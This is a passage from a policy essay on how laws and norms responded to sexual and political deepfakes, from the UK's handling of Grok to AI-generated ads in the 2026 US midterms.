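The first two steps come from Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The jurisdiction problem arose because the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search engines and pornography sites. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that these categories include a picture posted as a reply on X, but not the same picture when Grok makes it for one person in its separate app. Parliament passed the act almost a year after ChatGPT's release, so a lack of warning explains little of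 this gap.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records one concrete result: after investigators noticed that some pornography on X was still visible to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults, X fixed the problem. Ofcom says the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case.

The scandal had a clearer effect on a British law that had already passed, prompting the government to bring it into force. Campaigners, with the help of the Conservative peer Charlotte Owen, had spent years asking Parliament to ban making sexual deepfakes as well as sharing them. Parliament did so in June 2025, but the government did not immediately bring the new offense into force. In January 2026, with Grok in the headlines, ministers promised to do so, and the offense took effect in February.

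Ofcom has since added duties for platforms, and in September it told companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures that stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading (Ofcom, 2026).

In the United States, the Senate reacted to Grok within days by passing a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them. It had passed a similar bill in 2024, after the Swift images, but the House did not pass it. Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology, and in July xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt, despises the apps but thinks the company is right that the ban is so broad that it violates the First Amendment. He would rather people shunned those who use the apps, and writes that "norms take time to form".

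X itself provided the quickest defense in this episode, because it hosted the model and could change it overnight. But X had the same control in December and let the feature run until a scandal and pressure from several regulators gave it a reason to act.

### A law on the books and fewer fakes

In 1994 England made it illegal to create or share a "pseudo-photograph" of child sexual abuse, an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. This law does very well by the measure of the five dates, because it was binding 23 years before deepfakes appeared. But it did not stop the supply once generators improved. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 the year before, though part of that rise may reflect better searching.

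Nobody has a reliable count of sexual deepfakes of adults from before and after any of the new laws. One visible change was the closure of MrDeepfakes, a website for sexual deepfakes, in May 2025. Its operators blamed the withdrawal of a service provider. The US House had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, which may have led the provider to withdraw, but nobody has confirmed this.

Enforcement figures can also mislead. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of a nudify site £50,000 for failing to check that visitors were adults, so the fine was not a penalty for sexual deepfakes themselves.

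### Political laws that came before the fakes

In May 2018 a Belgian socialist party posted a fake video of Donald Trump telling Belgians to leave the Paris climate agreement. The party meant it as an obvious joke to promote a petition, but some commenters believed it. Researchers had started to predict episodes like this, and for the next few years predictions far outnumbered cases.

Texas lawmakers acted on the predictions by making it a crime, from September 2019, to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. California banned materially deceptive fakes of candidates in the last 60 days of a campaign, unless they carried a label. The best-known fake of an American politician at the time was a video of Nancy Pelosi that someone had simply slowed down to make her sound drunk.

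The first political laws took about 20 months after FakeApp to arrive, almost exactly as long as the first laws on sexual deepfakes. This is good evidence that legislatures can pass a statute in response to a forecast, without much harm or exposure. It is weaker evidence for the acclimatization rationale, because no company had to preview a generator for people to make the forecast.

The federal government did not follow the states. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule on AI in campaign ads. It said its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate applied regardless of the technology used.

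### What researchers counted in 2024

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many commentators expected deepfakes to disrupt them. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections, collected by *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing a photograph.

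The Alan Turing Institute found 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no sign that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers identified.

These counts show that the flood forecast for 2024 did not happen, but they do not show that societies had prepared for one. The researchers could count only what became public, which left out private messages and fakes in languages that few fact-checkers read. A viral fake can also humiliate a candidate or keep some people from voting without changing the election result. Good defenses, weak tools or a lack of interest among campaigns could each explain a quiet year.

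Enforcement was uneven even in the famous case of the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant who ordered the call, $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every criminal charge in June 2025. Kramer had argued that he wanted to warn people about AI.

### California's laws in court

In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which a clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California Governor Gavin Newsom responded that such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills. One banned deceptive election fakes in the 120 days before a vote, let anyone who saw one sue, and allowed parody only with a prominent label. The other required large platforms to block or label such fakes.

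Christopher Kohls, who had made the parody, sued at once. Two weeks later a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked the state from enforcing most of the first law. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks, but held that the law restricted far too much political speech when candidates could answer a false video with a true one. The required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. He rejected the one for platforms because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what users post.

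The rulings left states with narrower options, such as requiring campaigns to label AI material in their own paid ads. California also has such a law, which was not at issue in Kohls's case. Courts have traditionally accepted disclosure rules for campaign ads much more readily than bans.

By June 2026 more than 30 states had laws on AI in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most require a visible or audible label. Colorado and Washington also require one in the file's metadata, and a few states ban some fakes outright. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* adds that many of the laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. In Texas, which had acted first, the House passed a disclosure bill for these ads in 2025, but the Senate did not.

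### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. It published three counts during the 2026 midterms:

| Count published | Ads | Spending | Ads that disclosed AI | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
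| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% |

The May figures come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the September figures come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count, which runs to October 11, comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a final total from Poynter and put the Republican share of the ads at 90%.

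*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for all political advertising, so AI ads accounted for between 1% and 2% of the total.

The project counted any ad that AI had helped to make, so not all of them were deepfakes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, gives the example of an AI-generated handshake used in place of stock footage. At the other extreme, Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran an ad in which his opponent, James Talarico, appeared to rewrite the Book of Genesis and draw in a Bible with crayons. Dale Leal says the words were past remarks by Talarico, put into an invented scene, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appeared after 20 seconds.

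An ad about New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had no notice. It showed her walking with Mayor Zohran Mamdani and telling him not to say "affordable", which she never did (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*).

The project's method exaggerates the fall in the share of labeled ads. In May its staff relied mainly on news reports and on searches for AI disclaimers, which naturally turn up labeled ads. By September its coders were also picking out ads that looked synthetic. The percentages imply that only about 9 of the 56 ads added between September and October disclosed their use of AI. The October share is the better estimate because of the broader search, but even that may be too high, since the project surely missed some ads whose makers hid their use of AI well.

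Most of the unlabeled ads may also have been legal. A campaign in a state without a law has nothing to disclose, an ad that runs in July may fall outside the 60 or 90 days before an election that a law covers, and many laws exempt satire. Opponents can still object to an ad, but complaints and letters are a slow defense in a campaign that ends in weeks. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that when New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an unlabeled Republican ad, the Republican replied that it was satire. Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for the House in Wisconsin, sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter over his AI ads, according to Walker.

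### Why campaigns avoid the label

Campaigns have a good reason to leave AI labels off their ads. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates* (2024) describes an experiment in which Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed people ads for invented candidates, some with an AI label. Viewers thought less of the candidate who had run the labeled ad.

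Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that a later study by the political consultants' foundation found that a disclaimer made viewers more skeptical of an ad's message even if the ad contained no AI material. Consultants would like fewer disclosure rules, so they have an interest in this result, but it agrees with Brennen's.

A label that makes voters doubt an ad is useful if the ad shows a fabricated scene, but misleading if the ad makes a true statement with an AI-generated handshake in the background. Either way, the doubt hurts campaigns that disclose their use of AI, while campaigns that don't disclose it avoid that harm unless someone catches and punishes the omission.

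### Whether a norm ever existed

In May 2023 the American Association of Political Consultants declared that deceptive deepfakes violate its code of ethics. In a survey that its foundation released in October 2026, 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, Greenwood reports.

Campaigns' behavior matched the norm for a while. They bought almost no AI ads in 2024, and a November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that they were still wary of how the press and public would react. That autumn Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, posted a deepfake ad that used racist stereotypes against Mamdani and soon deleted it, according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). He probably deleted it because he decided it did him more harm than good.

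The norm was easy to keep in 2024, though, because campaigns could not readily generate a realistic scene of an opponent talking. Google's Veo 3 made that simple in May 2025, and within a year campaigns were doing it often. Twenty of the 33 ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's first count had appeared since the beginning of April 2026.

The change was also mostly among Republicans. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) found in April that Democrats, with few exceptions, were not using AI in ads. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept such ads because their leaders favor AI. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's own AI images have a normalizing effect. Republicans also used the ads against one another. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in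 January Senator John Cornyn posted a fake video, without a disclosure, that showed his primary opponent Wesley Hunt as a show dog.

A weak norm probably existed, and one party largely dropped it once the tools were good enough to be worth using. The main uncertainty is how many of the 220 ads broke that norm. Cartoons and AI-made backgrounds don't break it, but the project's totals count them together with fabricated speech.

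News photographers kept their norm against faking pictures because their business depended on credibility and because an editor could refuse a faked picture. Both protections are weaker in political advertising. A campaign needs to win only once, in November, so it has less reason to protect its long-term credibility. Federal law also forbids broadcasters to censor a candidate's own ads, so a Texas station that objected to Paxton's Bible scene could not have rejected the ad on that ground.

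### Whether the ads worked

Talarico won his race. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Mamdani had won the year before, and so had Ghazala Hashmi in Virginia. Hashmi's opponent had debated an AI version of her after she declined to debate him in person.

This record is reassuring but proves little. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads in a year when they lost heavily for many other reasons, so their candidates would often have lost whatever they broadcast. Talarico could have lost votes to the ads and still been ahead. Measuring their effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them, ideally alongside a third group who saw an ordinary attack ad. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI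 and have many uses left to try. Her radio version, *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), adds that the data AI companies gathered in this election will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences.

Ridout worries more about effects that would not show up in election results. Voters may recognize that an ad is AI-generated and still be influenced by its message, as viewers of flagged deepfakes were in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments. Or they may stop believing anything, which helps politicians who want to deny that a genuine recording is real.

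### Dates for the two harms

| | Sexual deepfakes | Political deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wide availability | January 2018, with FakeApp | January 2018 for face swaps; May 2025 for scenes with speech |
| First documented deception | Late 2017, though many viewers knew the videos were fake | May 2018, in Belgium |
| First written norm | February 2018, at Reddit | Around 2019, in platform policies; May 2023 among US consultants |
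| First routine check | December 2021, for images that victims had reported | Not established |
| First binding rule | July 2019 in Virginia; May 2025 in US federal law | September 2019 in Texas; no specific federal law on campaign ads |

States acted equally quickly on sexual and political deepfakes, but Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes almost unanimously and left political ones to the states and the courts. The First Amendment explains part of the difference, because judges protect political speech far more strongly than intimate pictures published without consent. Legislators' own interests may explain the rest, since hardly anyone in Congress will defend sexual deepfakes in public, while a rule on campaign ads would bind the people voting on it.

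Legislators had more warning about political deepfakes than about sexual ones, so they passed laws earlier relative to the harm, but the laws were no better. Texas passed its statute about seven years before Paxton's ad, but it requires an intent to deceive, which is harder to prove against a campaign that puts a small notice on the screen after 20 seconds.
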